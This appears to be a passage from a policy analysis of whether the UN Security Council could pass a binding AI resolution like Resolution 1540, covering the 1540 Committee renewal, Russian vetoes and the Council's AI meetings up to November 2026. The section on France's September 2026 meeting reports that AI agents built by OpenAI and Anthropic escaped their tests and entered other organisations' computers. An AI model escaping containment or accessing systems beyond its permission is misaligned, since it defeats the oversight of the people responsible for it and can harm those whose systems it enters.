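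At open consultations in the spring of 2022, the United States argued that the experts should be able to work "without having to seek individual approval for each and every action", and said that no other subsidiary body of the Council operated under such constraints. Russia wanted the experts to have a more limited role. More broadly, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2022), China and Russia opposed major changes to the committee, while Mexico, Britain, the United States and several others wanted more substantial measures.

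The members first argued about this over the report on the review. After the committee considered a first draft, they took more than two months to agree on a final one, and Russia, which sent an official from Moscow, was especially active in trying to weaken it. They disagreed about the financing of proliferation, how closely the committee should work with the Council's counter-terrorism bodies, and how to refer to new and emerging technologies. The last dispute is a bad sign for an AI resolution, because the members struggled to agree on how to mention technology even in a report with non-binding recommendations. They settled on fairly general recommendations and approved the report on 29 November, a day before the mandate ran out.

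Mexico had meanwhile begun negotiating the renewal. It circulated a draft on 14 November and revised it three times. On 28 November it put the fourth version under a silence procedure, in which a text counts as agreed unless a member objects before a deadline. Russia objected to an annex that set out the roles and responsibilities of the Group of Experts, and to an operative paragraph encouraging the committee to consider women's full and equal participation in its work. Russia has often argued that women's rights belong in other UN bodies.

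Mexico postponed the vote by a day and replaced the annex with an instruction to the committee to review its internal guidelines on the experts by 30 April 2023. It also softened the paragraph on women, but Russia was still not satisfied and submitted a rival draft that only renewed the mandate. After more talks, Mexico moved the language on women to the preamble, and Russia withdrew its draft. The Council adopted Resolution 2663 unanimously on 30 November.

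The resolution keeps the committee and its experts until 30 November 2032 and leaves every duty in Resolution 1540 unchanged. It requires the committee to conduct two more comprehensive reviews, the first before December 2027. It also calls on states to "take into account" how advances in science and technology affect their implementation. This is about as close as the Council came to addressing AI, and "calls on" makes it a request, as discussed earlier.

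The supporters of a stronger committee lost a provision on finance as well as the annex. The British representative regretted that the mandate did not go further in supporting implementation, "including on proliferation finance", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Extends Mandate of Committee Monitoring Nuclear, Biological, Chemical Weapons* (2022). He and the American representative blamed "one Council member", which Davenport identifies as Russia. The American also spoke of members "from whom we see recalcitrance and cynicism".

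Like Russia, China and India preferred to leave the experts' role to the committee's internal guidelines, while France, Britain, the United States, Albania, Ireland, Norway and Mexico favoured the annex. China did not have to object publicly because Russia was already doing so. China's representative told the Council that the committee should support states' leading role in setting priorities and protect developing countries' right to peaceful technology. China had also raised the concern about peaceful technology in 2004, and a sponsor who satisfied Russia would still have to address it.

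Leaving the matter to the committee was a larger concession than it looked, because Russia could block the same changes there. Russia also made a concession by accepting a reference to women that its own draft had left out, and Nebenzia spoke after the vote as a co-sponsor of the resolution. Nine months into the war, Russian and Western diplomats could still compromise on a text on this subject and vote for it.

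### The vote on biological laboratories

Four weeks before the Council adopted Resolution 2663 on 30 November, the same fifteen governments had voted on another text about biological weapons, and the five permanent members had split. Russia claimed that the United States and Ukraine were breaking the Biological Weapons Convention at laboratories in Ukraine. Article VI of the convention lets a member state ask the Security Council to investigate a suspected breach. Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022) recounts that Russia lodged a formal complaint on 24 October, argued that the two governments had not given the "necessary explanations", and attached a draft resolution. The draft would have set up a commission of all fifteen Council members to investigate and report by 30 November.

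On 2 November the draft got two votes, from Russia and China. France, Britain and the United States voted against it, and all ten elected members abstained, the United Nations reported. The draft needed nine votes to pass, so it would have failed even without the three votes against it.

Russia's draft accused two governments, while Resolution 2663 dealt with non-State actors and accused nobody. The topic of biological weapons cannot explain why the draft failed so badly and Resolution 2663 passed unanimously, because the draft's subject matter overlapped heavily with that of Resolution 1540.

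The permanent members' attitudes to international scrutiny also depended on who was being scrutinized. Russia did not want the 1540 Committee to judge states, but it asked for a commission to investigate its allegations against the United States and Ukraine. The three Western members wanted more independent experts on the committee, but they voted against the commission. Self-interest was not their only reason, since they regarded the allegations as disinformation. Still, a future request to inspect an American or Chinese AI laboratory could easily meet the same response. The government under suspicion would call the request political, and its allies would probably agree.

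### The committee after the renewal

Resolution 2663 set a yearly schedule for the committee, with a programme of work by the end of January and a briefing to the Council by its chair in the first quarter. It did not give the experts more independence, and the review of the guidelines does not seem to have either. After the April 2023 deadline, the Stimson Center found that the experts still could not approach a state unprompted or advise a government directly on how best to carry out the resolution. The committee also has no structured way to assess which risks are greatest, so states tend to start with whatever they already care about or can most easily get help with.

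Some of the committee's modest tasks have also stalled. In 2011 the Council asked it to consider producing a technical reference guide for states that wanted one, and it never did. Forty-seven states have submitted voluntary action plans. Researchers surveyed the national officials responsible for contact with the committee, reaching 105 of the 123 states that had named one in 2020, and got 34 replies. Many of the officials who replied found reporting difficult and were unsure of their role.

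Still, by February 2022 the committee and its experts had reviewed more than 500 national reports from 185 countries, according to the British representative. The committee has also suffered from quarrels that have little to do with its subject. In 2025 the Council's members took months to agree on who would chair their committees.

### Why renewing was easier than adding a duty

If Russia had vetoed the renewal, the committee would have closed, but Russia's own obligations under Resolution 1540 would have stayed the same. Russia would have gained very little and angered countries that rely on the committee for technical help. The United States and Britain could have refused the weakened text, with the same result. Because both sides preferred a plain renewal to none, Russia, which wanted the least change, had the stronger bargaining position and used it.

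Even so, the Council does not renew every mandate. In March 2024 Russia vetoed an extension for the panel of experts that monitored sanctions on North Korea, although thirteen members voted for it and China abstained. The panel investigated violations and published its findings, and it was then looking into reports of North Korean arms shipments to Russia. The 1540 Committee's experts cannot open an inquiry into anyone, which probably explains much of why Russia co-sponsored that committee's renewal but ended the North Korea panel. In April 2024 Russia also vetoed a draft resolution on nuclear weapons in outer space.

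The renewal is therefore good evidence that none of the five wanted to end the existing light regime. It also suggests that they still share the aim of keeping these weapons from terrorists, because Russia could have let the committee lapse with little direct harm to itself but negotiated instead. It is much weaker evidence about whether they would accept new duties. When some members tried to give nine experts a clearer role, Russia resisted, China and India tended to side with it, and the others gave in to save the committee.

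A sponsor of an AI resolution would be in a weaker position than Mexico was in 2022, because no deadline would force a decision. If the talks failed, no committee would close and no assistance programme would end. A permanent member that disliked the draft could keep asking for changes indefinitely.

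## Russia's 2024 veto on nuclear weapons in outer space

On 24 April 2024 Russia vetoed a draft resolution whose central paragraph repeated a duty that Moscow had accepted by treaty in 1967. The draft would have created no new binding obligation, and thirteen of the Council's fifteen members voted for it. Four weeks later Russia proposed its own draft, which contained most of the same text. If a permanent member will veto something this mild, a binding resolution on AI may have little chance, but that depends on why Russia used its veto, and only some of its reasons would apply to AI.

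### The treaty and the accusation

Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty bars states from putting nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction into orbit, installing them on celestial bodies, or otherwise stationing them in space. All five permanent members are parties to the treaty. The article does not ban conventional weapons in orbit, which Russia wanted the Council to address in 2024. It also does not ban developing a nuclear weapon meant for orbit, which the United States accused Russia of doing.

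In February 2024, the White House said that Russia had obtained a "troubling" anti-satellite capability that was not yet operational, according to PBS's *Russia vetoes UN resolution on preventing nuclear arms race in space*. A nuclear explosion in orbit could destroy thousands of satellites, whoever owned them. President Vladimir Putin called the accusation "unfounded" on 29 February and said that the Americans were trying to drag Russia into negotiations on terms that suited only them. Outsiders could not check the intelligence behind the American claim.

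### What the United States and Japan proposed

The United States and Japan gave the other Council members a first draft on 14 March and announced it publicly four days later. In the version circulated for the vote (UN Security Council, 2024), paragraph 4 affirmed the duties in Article IV almost word for word. The draft's main addition to the treaty was paragraph 6, which called on states not to develop weapons of mass destruction "specifically designed to be placed in orbit" and closely matched the American accusation.

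Even so, the addition was only a request. The draft did not invoke Chapter VII, and it used the verb "decides" only in the closing formula that keeps a subject on the Council's agenda. Elsewhere it used only "urges", "emphasizes", "affirms" and "calls upon". The draft was therefore legally weaker than the lightest obligation considered for AI, which would require every state to make misuse a criminal offence.

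Sixty-five states sponsored it, including Britain and France. It would have been the Council's first resolution on outer space.

### A wider scope and a rival text

Russia called the draft one-sided and asked for a scope that the sponsors could not accept. After vetoing the draft, Russia proposed its own text.

Security Council Report's *Vote on Draft Resolution on Weapons of Mass Destruction in Outer Space* (2024) describes contentious talks that involved two rounds of meetings and three revised drafts. The sponsors put a fourth version under a silence procedure, which China and Russia broke on 11 April. Russia wanted the Council to call on all states "to prevent for all time the placement of weapons in outer space", whatever the type of weapon, and to seek binding treaties to that effect. The sponsors tried to compromise with a paragraph on the need for further measures, including "legally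 binding instruments". Russia still submitted its proposal as a formal amendment, which China joined.

The United States had rejected the idea behind the amendment for years. In 2008, China and Russia proposed a treaty against weapons in space. The United States replied in a 2018 diplomatic note that nobody could satisfactorily define a space weapon, because many satellites have both civilian and military uses, and that inspectors could not check objects in orbit. Japan added in 2024 that the treaty would not cover missiles fired from the ground, such as the one Russia used to destroy a satellite in 2021.

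Russia must have known that its amendment would fail. The paragraph it proposed was identical to one in a General Assembly resolution on which the same fifteen governments had taken positions in October 2023. Seven had supported that resolution, seven had opposed it and Switzerland had abstained. All fifteen voted the same way on 24 April 2024. But the amendment forced the United States, Britain and France to vote publicly against a call to keep weapons out of space just before Russia cast its veto.

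Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, told the UN Security Council's *9616th meeting* (2024) that banning only weapons of mass destruction was "like trying to install a roof on a house before the walls are built". He also said the sponsors had taken none of Russia's concerns into account, an exaggeration given the paragraph they had added. China abstained, saying it agreed with the draft's statements about the treaty but found the draft as a whole "incomplete and unbalanced".

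A 2022 General Assembly resolution requires the Assembly to meet within ten working days of any veto, which gave Russia a reason to have its own proposal ready. Russia circulated a rival draft on 30 April, before the Assembly debated the veto on 6 May, so it could present itself as the government that wanted the stronger ban.

Russia held one round of negotiations on its rival draft. Japan objected to a revised version on 13 May, and Russia finalised the text the same day, according to Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution on the Prevention of an Arms Race* (2024). Russia, China, Belarus, Nicaragua, North Korea and Syria sponsored the draft. The French representative counted fifteen paragraphs taken directly from the draft that Russia had vetoed. The main additions were the failed amendment and a call to conclude a treaty "at the earliest possible date".

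| Text and date | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–Russian amendment, 24 April | 7, including China and Russia | 7, including Britain, France and the United States | Switzerland |
| US–Japanese draft, 24 April | 13, including Britain, France and the United States | Russia | China |
| Russian draft, 20 May | 7, including China and Russia | 7, including Britain, France and the United States | Switzerland |

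Ecuador voted for all three texts, but at the UN Security Council's *9630th meeting* (2024) its ambassador asked why Russia had put the Council through "a useless process whose outcome was already known". Before the vote, Russia's ambassador, Nebenzia, had called it "a unique moment of truth for our Western colleagues". After losing, he said, "On the whole, we are pleased with the results of the voting". His remarks suggest that Russia's aim was not to have its draft adopted.

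### Was Russia protecting a weapon?

Washington explained the veto as an attempt to protect a weapons programme. The American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, said Putin had denied any intention to put nuclear weapons in space. She asked why Russia, if it was following the rules, would not support a draft that reaffirmed them, and added, "What could they possibly be hiding?" The veto made the accusation more believable. Kuramitsu (2024), in *Russia Vetoes UN Resolution on Outer Space Treaty*, reported that it raised fresh concern about a nuclear weapon against satellites. Paragraph 6 of the draft would also have been awkward for Russia if the intelligence was right, because it called on states to stop the kind of work that the Americans said was under way.

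The vetoed draft would not have stopped a weapons programme. Russia could have abstained, or even voted yes, and carried on in secret without breaching any new legal duty. Russia's own draft in May repeated the request not to develop such weapons, in the same words. Japan's ambassador said drily that he was pleased to see its sponsors ready to commit to the principle. Russia risked little by including the request, because it could be almost certain that its draft would fail.

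Russia dismissed the draft as a publicity exercise. Nebenzia said that the treaty had banned these weapons for 57 years and that the Americans had proposed repeating the ban only "to vilify the Russian Federation". He also accused them of singling out weapons of mass destruction so that they could keep putting other weapons in space. He asked what the draft had been for, since Thomas-Greenfield had conceded that the veto left Russia's treaty obligations intact.

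The timing gives some support to the claim that the draft was meant to embarrass Russia. The United States accused Russia in February and announced a draft in March that addressed the substance of the accusation. US officials had probably considered how a Russian veto would look. But the Council often reaffirms existing obligations, and all ten elected members voted for the draft, including five that also supported Russia's amendment. Russia could also have defeated any such plan by voting for the draft.

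The American claim about other weapons in space was also hard to check. On 20 May the US representative said that four days earlier Russia had launched a satellite that was probably a weapon into the same orbit as a US government satellite. If he was right, Russia was sponsoring a call to keep all weapons out of space days after putting one there. Either way, the episode illustrated the American objection to a general ban, since the two governments could not agree on whether a particular satellite was a weapon.

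Both explanations could be true, because an accusation can be accurate and also useful as publicity. Under either explanation, Russia vetoed the draft because it saw itself as the target.

Nebenzia's other objection would apply whoever the target was. He called the draft an attempt to "introduce new restrictions" that the treaty did not contain and said that the Council was "not the place to do that". India and Pakistan had said something similar about Resolution 1540, though Russia had then claimed to be one of that resolution's initiators. Nebenzia's objection is also hard to reconcile with his complaint that the draft merely repeated the treaty. The new restrictions he had in mind were presumably those in paragraph 6, which Russia copied into its own draft. Malta and Japan both remarked on the inconsistency. The Western members were not entirely consistent either. In April they wanted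 the Council to address weapons in space, but in May several of them argued that it should not prejudge debates in the disarmament bodies.

### The veto on the North Korea panel

On 28 March 2024, four weeks before the space vote, Russia vetoed another resolution on weapons of mass destruction. It would have renewed the panel of experts that had monitored sanctions on North Korea since 2009, and the panel closed at the end of April. As in the space talks, Russia had asked for much more than the sponsor offered. It wanted the sanctions themselves to lapse unless the Council renewed them regularly, and the United States and its allies would not accept that.

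The sanctions had no expiry date, so they stayed in force after the panel closed. Russia could end the monitoring by itself, but to end the sanctions it would have needed nine votes and the consent of the other four permanent members. In October 2024 the United States, Japan, South Korea and eight other governments set up their own monitoring team. The team can publish findings, but it has no Council mandate and Russia does not recognise it.

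Russia had a more concrete motive for this veto than for the one in the space vote, because the panel had been investigating Russia's reported arms imports from North Korea. The veto shows that Russia is prepared to end a body that investigates its conduct. A sponsor that wanted an expert panel on AI would have to choose between a mandate that expires, which any permanent member could end by vetoing its renewal, and a permanent one, which would be harder to get past all five.

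### How much of this applies to AI

On the day of the veto, South Korea's representative listed AI among the new fields complicating international security and said that the draft could have been a meaningful step towards dealing with them. The analogy with AI is weaker than he implied. In practice only states can put a nuclear weapon into orbit, so a resolution on the subject is bound to be about governments, and this one was about Russia in particular. An AI resolution modelled on Resolution 1540 would deal with terrorists and other private actors. Russia could accept a misuse offence without having to defend its own arsenal, and nobody could read its yes vote as an admission.

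The heavier the obligations in an AI resolution, the more it would resemble the one Russia vetoed. A duty on developers to maintain safeguards would apply to companies, some of which also work for governments. Controls on releasing models could prevent a state from sharing a model with its allies. International inspection would make the resemblance close, because a permanent member would be letting outsiders examine technology that it regards as a national asset.

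An AI resolution's chances would also depend heavily on its sponsor. Japan's co-sponsorship did not soften Russia's opposition in 2024. Russia referred to the "American and Japanese" draft throughout and treated Japan as an American ally. A close American ally might do no better with AI, especially if Washington had just accused Russia or China of misusing it. Mexico had more success with the 1540 Committee in 2022, though it was asking for much less. An AI draft that made no accusations and came from an elected member outside the Western alliances would at least deprive Russia of the complaint it made most often in 2024.

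A narrow draft could still prompt a demand for a wider one. Russia, which has separate objections to the Council dealing with AI at all, could ask why the Council was worrying about terrorists using chatbots while armies were putting AI into their weapons. It could then propose an amendment on military AI that the United States would be bound to reject. Anyone who wanted to resist controls on developers could reuse Washington's own 2018 argument, since AI models also have both civilian and military uses and are hard to inspect.

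Such an amendment might do better than the one on space, which fell two votes short of the nine it needed. Five of the ten elected members supported that amendment, all from Africa or Latin America and the Caribbean, and the elected membership changes every year. If it had received nine votes, the Western permanent members could have stopped it only by vetoing it. The sponsor of an AI resolution would have to count the votes for likely amendments as carefully as the votes for its own text.

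## The Council's meetings on AI since 2023

Between July 2023 and November 2026, the Security Council held at least five formal meetings on artificial intelligence. No government appears to have put a draft resolution on AI to a vote at any of them, so the permanent members have argued about the subject without having to accept or veto a text. The closest thing to a draft was a proposal from the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who suggested in September 2026 that states begin with a ban on using AI to make biological weapons.

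### How AI gets a meeting

The Council's presidency rotates monthly among its members in English alphabetical order. About 90% of the agenda is regular or mandatory meetings, according to Fakti.bg's *Historic moment for Latvia* (2026), but the president can add one or two sessions on a subject it cares about. All five meetings on AI were added this way. In each case, the president chose a theme, invited outside experts to brief the members, and placed the meeting under "maintenance of international peace and security", an agenda item so broad that members can discuss AI without first conceding that it threatens the peace.

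| Date | Convenor | Theme | Speakers included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | Britain | AI: opportunities and risks for international peace and security | UN Secretary-General António Guterres; Jack Clark of Anthropic |
| December 2024 | United States | AI and the maintenance of international peace and security | Guterres |
| 24 September 2025 | South Korea | AI and international peace and security | Guterres; the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Yejin Choi |
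| 23 September 2026 | France | AI and international security | Bengio; the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face |
| 24 November 2026 | Latvia | Conflict resolution in an era of rapid technological change | Guterres; speakers from the Red Cross, the International Peace Institute and Microsoft |

The South Korean and Latvian meetings were open debates, in which states outside the Council could also speak. Members have held informal meetings too. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) mentions one on hate speech and disinformation that Albania and the United Arab Emirates organised in December 2023.

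A Council meeting can end without any agreed text. A president that wants a text but not a resolution can seek a presidential statement, which it issues on behalf of the whole Council. Such a statement does not create obligations for states, but in one respect it is harder to get than a resolution, because all fifteen members have to agree on the wording and a doubtful member cannot abstain.

### Weapons at the first three meetings

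The biological danger came up at the first meeting, in 2023. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that a system that helps people understand biology might also help them construct biological weapons, according to the machine-made transcript in Digital Watch's *UNSC meeting*. He wanted better ways to test what such systems can do. Guterres warned that terrorists, criminals or states could use AI to cause death on a huge scale. He also thought the older controls would fit AI badly, because some powerful models were already widely available and because AI tools, unlike nuclear material or chemical and biological agents, can move around the world with very little trace.

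Guterres welcomed calls for a new UN body on AI and gave the International Atomic Energy Agency as one possible model. He announced a more modest step that did not need a Council decision, an advisory board that would report to him on the options.

In December 2024 the US Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, chaired the second meeting. This time Guterres spoke mainly about what governments do with AI. In his remarks, published by the United Nations as *Secretary-General Tells Security Council That ‘AI’ Must Never Equal ‘Advancing Inequality’*, he called the integration of AI with nuclear weapons "particularly alarming" and repeated his demand for a ban on autonomous weapons that kill without human control. A resolution on these concerns would regulate the permanent members' own forces, which the Council was careful not to do in Resolution 1540.

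South Korea's debate in 2025 came closer to the subject of Resolution 1540. The transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025) quotes Guterres as saying that AI "must never lower barriers to acquiring or using prohibited weapons". Bengio, who chairs an international scientific report on AI safety, told members that AI could lower the barriers to developing chemical and biological weapons. He added that countries that do not trust each other would need technical means of verifying any agreement on AI, which researchers were still developing. If he is right, inspectors do not yet know how to carry out the international inspections that a resolution's sponsor might want.

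These remarks took up a few sentences of a three-hour debate. Other speakers dealt with drones, disinformation, jobs and the gap between rich and poor countries. Poland's president did say the Council could take the lead in developing rules, but he meant rules on the use of AI in armed conflict, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*.

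### France's meeting of September 2026

France convened the fourth meeting during the General Assembly's annual gathering of leaders, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired it. It was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Barrot gave his reasons in an essay for the magazine Le Grand Continent, *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026). Models built by OpenAI and Anthropic had got out of their tests and into other organisations' computers that summer, and France judged the risk serious enough for the Council.

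Those incidents concerned loss of control, not weapons of mass destruction. A European diplomat told Reuters before the meeting that loss of control was its main subject (*AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings*, The Straits Times). But France also argued that AI was making expertise with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. This second argument would be more useful to the sponsor of an AI version of Resolution 1540, who could base it on the Council's 2004 finding. That finding does not cover runaway AI agents.

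Bengio spoke first. He said countries needed to cooperate against catastrophic misuse, concentrated power and loss of control, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He asked for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared system for reporting incidents, and international agreements to promote safe-by-design AI. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also called for governments to license frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. This could be a heavy demand, because licensing would amount to release control if developers needed a licence before publishing a model.

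Bengio acknowledged that many people see the companies' warnings as a marketing stunt. He replied that independent experts had confirmed how the agents behaved that summer. This is a fair answer about loss of control, but it does not settle how much AI helps someone make a weapon, for which there is still much less evidence.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked for common standards for measuring the capabilities and risks of frontier models, fast and accurate reporting of incidents, and secure channels for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts to share new vulnerabilities. Xinhua's account of his requests includes no rule on weapons, but a developer safeguards duty would need measurement standards of this kind.

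Altman probably does not want the Security Council to write those standards. In July 2026 he had proposed a forum led by the United States, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Countries and companies that joined and followed its rules would get access to the technology. A Council resolution, by contrast, would bind every state and offer most of them nothing in return. The forum would also leave Washington in charge, which China and Russia would have little reason to accept.

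The fourth briefer was Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. He suggested requiring companies to disclose full records of what their agents did, and he defended open-source tools.

### Amodei's narrow ban

Dario Amodei of Anthropic spoke by video. He told members that misuse and loss of control were serious enough for the Security Council and should not be left to economic or technology ministries, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*, recounts. He proposed that states cooperate in three areas:

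- narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons;
- systems of evaluation and verification, so that states could assess frontier models and check that others were keeping their commitments;
- common global standards for testing models, together with a system for notifying other countries of AI incidents that affect global security.

Of the four obligations compared here, the ban most resembles a misuse offence, because it forbids an act and does not regulate the product. Amodei's belief that every country could support it is reasonable, since no government claims a right to make biological weapons and the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its parties to develop them, whatever tools they use. But a ban that is easy to agree on may add almost nothing to what paragraph 2 of Resolution 1540 already covers.

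How much the ban would add depends on details that Amodei's proposal, as the press reported it, left open, most importantly whom it would bind. If it covered governments, it would overlap with the Convention, and permanent members could use it to accuse each other, as Russia did in 2022 over laboratories in Ukraine. Limiting it to non-State actors would avoid this and make it very similar to the 2004 bargain.

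It is also unclear what "using AI" means. A man who asks a model how to make a pathogen spread more easily, and intends to release it, has plainly used AI to develop a weapon. A vaccine researcher might ask much the same question for a legitimate reason, so the offence would have to depend on intent. It is less clear whether someone who only had the model translate a textbook would have broken the ban, or whether the model's developer or the person who posted its weights online would have. If the ban reached those last two, it would become a duty on developers to maintain safeguards or a control on releasing models, and governments that had welcomed it as narrow might well change their minds.

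Amodei also did not specify the ban's legal form. Stanciuc presents the ban as something Amodei asked the Council to back, but "agreements" could equally mean a treaty or a joint declaration, and a state can decline to sign either. Amodei's example left out chemical and nuclear weapons, which Resolution 1540 covers, and radiological weapons, which it does not.

A government might also refuse the ban because of the proposals that accompany it. Amodei's second area points towards international inspection and his third towards a safeguards duty. A permanent member that dislikes both could suspect that a harmless first agreement was meant to lead to them. A resolution's sponsor would do better to present the ban alone.

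No government appears to have offered to draft a binding resolution. RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ* reported that the United States spoke against global regulation and that the meeting ended without an international agreement or a common limit on the pace of AI development.

### Latvia's debate and the missing text

Two months later Latvia's president, Edgars Rinkēvičs, chaired an open debate on the broader theme of technology and conflict, in which 85 states took part, according to Huế Ngày Nay's *Việt Nam kêu gọi phát huy vai trò của công nghệ* (2026). Guterres warned that increasingly autonomous military capabilities were coming within reach of non-State armed groups, and mentioned the life sciences among the fields that worried him. Most of his speech was about warfare, disinformation and the race to build AI.

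Mixnews' *Быть на шаг впереди рисков* (2026) reported that Rinkēvičs asked for developers to test models before public release, for independent evaluation, and for countries to share information about incidents. The first two would form the core of a safeguards duty on developers, so at least one elected member favours the substance of a measure that goes further than a misuse offence. ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026) quoted India's ambassador as saying that misuse by terrorists and non-State actors was "a matter of grave concern". But India was among the sharpest critics of the Council's lawmaking in 2004, and it could easily share the concern again while objecting to the remedy.

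Latvia did not propose to turn any of this into law. According to Yeni Şafak's *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency*, its ambassador told reporters before the debate that the Council did not intend to set global rules for AI, which she saw as the General Assembly's job. Latvia and Greece instead set up an informal expert group of Council members on technology, peace and security. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reports that it first met on 18 November. The group could help members prepare a text, but it has no authority over states.

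The Council does not appear to have adopted a resolution or presidential statement devoted to AI by the end of November 2026. The UN publishes every text the Council adopts, and none devoted to AI appears in its summaries or in press accounts of these meetings. Drafts are harder to rule out, because the permanent members can exchange them privately for months, as they did before Resolution 1540.

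The Council can agree on statements about technology that concern its own work. In 2021 it recognised technology as a potential "force multiplier" for UN peacekeeping, but this did not commit any state to regulating companies.

### The General Assembly's panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the General Assembly created two bodies on AI that world leaders had committed to in the Global Digital Compact of 2024. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa, assesses the evidence. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, companies and others. The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, after the Panel presented a preliminary report. The second is due in New York in May 2027.

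Neither body can require a state to do anything. A researcher at Chatham House, a British policy institute, called their creation "a symbolic triumph" but expected them to be "mostly powerless", according to Semafor's *UN Security Council meets to discuss AI risks* (2025).

Many governments still prefer to work through the General Assembly, because all 193 UN members have a seat there and none has a veto. Rein Tammsaar, a co-chair of the Dialogue, told UN News (2026) that the developers of frontier AI are basically concentrated in the United States and China. Either country could veto a Council rule on AI, and states without such companies would have to obey any rule that passed, even if they had no vote on it.

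Poorer countries also tend to see a different problem. Tammsaar said they fear falling so far behind that they can never catch up. At the Council's debate in 2025, Algeria's foreign minister pointed out that Africa has 18% of the world's people but only 1% of its capacity to store and process data. Sierra Leone's foreign minister wanted a global framework to limit the power that a few countries and companies hold over everyone else. Poorer countries want more access to AI, and they could reasonably fear that a Council resolution against dangerous models would give rich countries an excuse to withhold useful ones. Poorer countries raised a similar worry about peaceful technology in 2004.

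A sponsor could cite the Panel's findings in support of a draft resolution, and they would be better evidence than the developers' reports on their own products. If the draft dealt only with non-State actors and weapons of mass destruction, the sponsor could also say truthfully that it was leaving the general regulation of AI to the Assembly. But the Assembly's bodies also give a reluctant permanent member an easy excuse for delay. It can praise the Dialogue, ask the Council to wait for the results, and accept no new duty in the meantime.

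## The United States: reasons for and against

The United States has not asked the Security Council to wait for the General Assembly's work on AI, because it objects to that work too. In February 2026 it and Paraguay cast the only votes in the Assembly against appointing the members of the scientific panel. That vote suggests the United States is not ready to accept binding law, but the proposals its officials have attacked are mostly much more demanding than a duty to prosecute terrorists. No narrow draft is under consideration, so the likely American vote can only be inferred from what officials have said about other proposals and from what the country would gain or lose.

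### What Washington has rejected

At the Council's debate on 24 September 2025, Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI". In NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN Secretary-General's envoy on technology, replied that it was a misrepresentation to say the UN was getting into regulation, which he said "stays where regulation can be done in sovereign jurisdictions". His description is accurate for the Assembly's panel and dialogue, but it would be only partly accurate for a Council resolution under Chapter VII, which would oblige national legislatures to act.

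Kratsios (2026) explained more of the reasoning five months later in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*. He said that AI governance "must be local" because it should serve the needs of particular people, and that rules for particular uses and sectors work best. In his view, a policy built around safety and "speculative risks" protects established companies from competition and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He also cited nuclear power as a warning, saying the world left it unrealised for decades. A sponsor who offered the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model, as Guterres did in 2023, would remind this administration of the outcome it wants to avoid for AI.

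President Donald Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, which he renamed "super intelligence". RedState's *Trump* (2026), which quotes the passage, reports that he promised not to "stifle growth" and planned to watch the technology through the Department of Justice. He added that other law enforcement bodies would "rein things in if we have to do that".

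Trump also dismissed warnings about AI, again calling them a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump rechristens artificial intelligence as ‘super intelligence’, dismisses AI risk concerns*, and comparing them to warnings about climate change, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026). The claims he mocked, according to MeriTalk, included that AI could "kill us all" and that robots could attack people. Those claims concern runaway machines, and he does not seem to have denied that a terrorist could use AI to make a weapon. He did say that "we have to be careful".

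Kratsios repeated the president's words to the Council the next day. He said that a "global regulator" would not secure a prosperous future, and that Americans' representatives would "legislate and regulate on the American people's behalf", as other countries' representatives should do for their own people. According to Anews, he also warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance" and said there was no reason to pause AI development or constrain it "with new global governance structures".

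Together these statements rule out a global regulator and international limits on how fast companies develop AI, but they do not rule out every binding rule that mentions AI. Resolution 1540 created no regulator and required each state to pass its own laws, which is close to what Kratsios recommends, except that he would let a state decline. An American official could support a misuse offence without contradicting any of these statements by arguing that punishing terrorists is law enforcement and has nothing to do with governing AI, while another could oppose it by quoting the same statements and arguing that "global governance" starts with small steps.

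### An administration that still uses the Council

Trump's government has no general objection to Council decisions. Qazinform's *Trump threatens Iran, pushes ‘Super Intelligence’ and challenges UN in sweeping address* (2026) reports that he rejected global government and thanked the Security Council for endorsing his Gaza peace plan in the same speech. He called the vote unanimous, but China and Russia abstained when the other thirteen members voted for the resolution in November 2025.

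Haiti is a closer example, because the threat there came from armed gangs, not a government. On 30 September 2025, six days after Kratsios first addressed the Council on AI, the Council used Chapter VII to authorise a larger international force against the gangs. The United States and Panama had drafted the resolution.

Washington wrote or co-wrote both texts, and neither restrained an American company. Its objection to global governance of AI seems to be about who would use the Council's power and against whom, so it matters a great deal who drafts the resolution. The State Department could present its own draft as a measure against terrorists, but if a European government proposed the same words, the White House might see them as the start of the scheme Trump had denounced.

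### What the United States would gain

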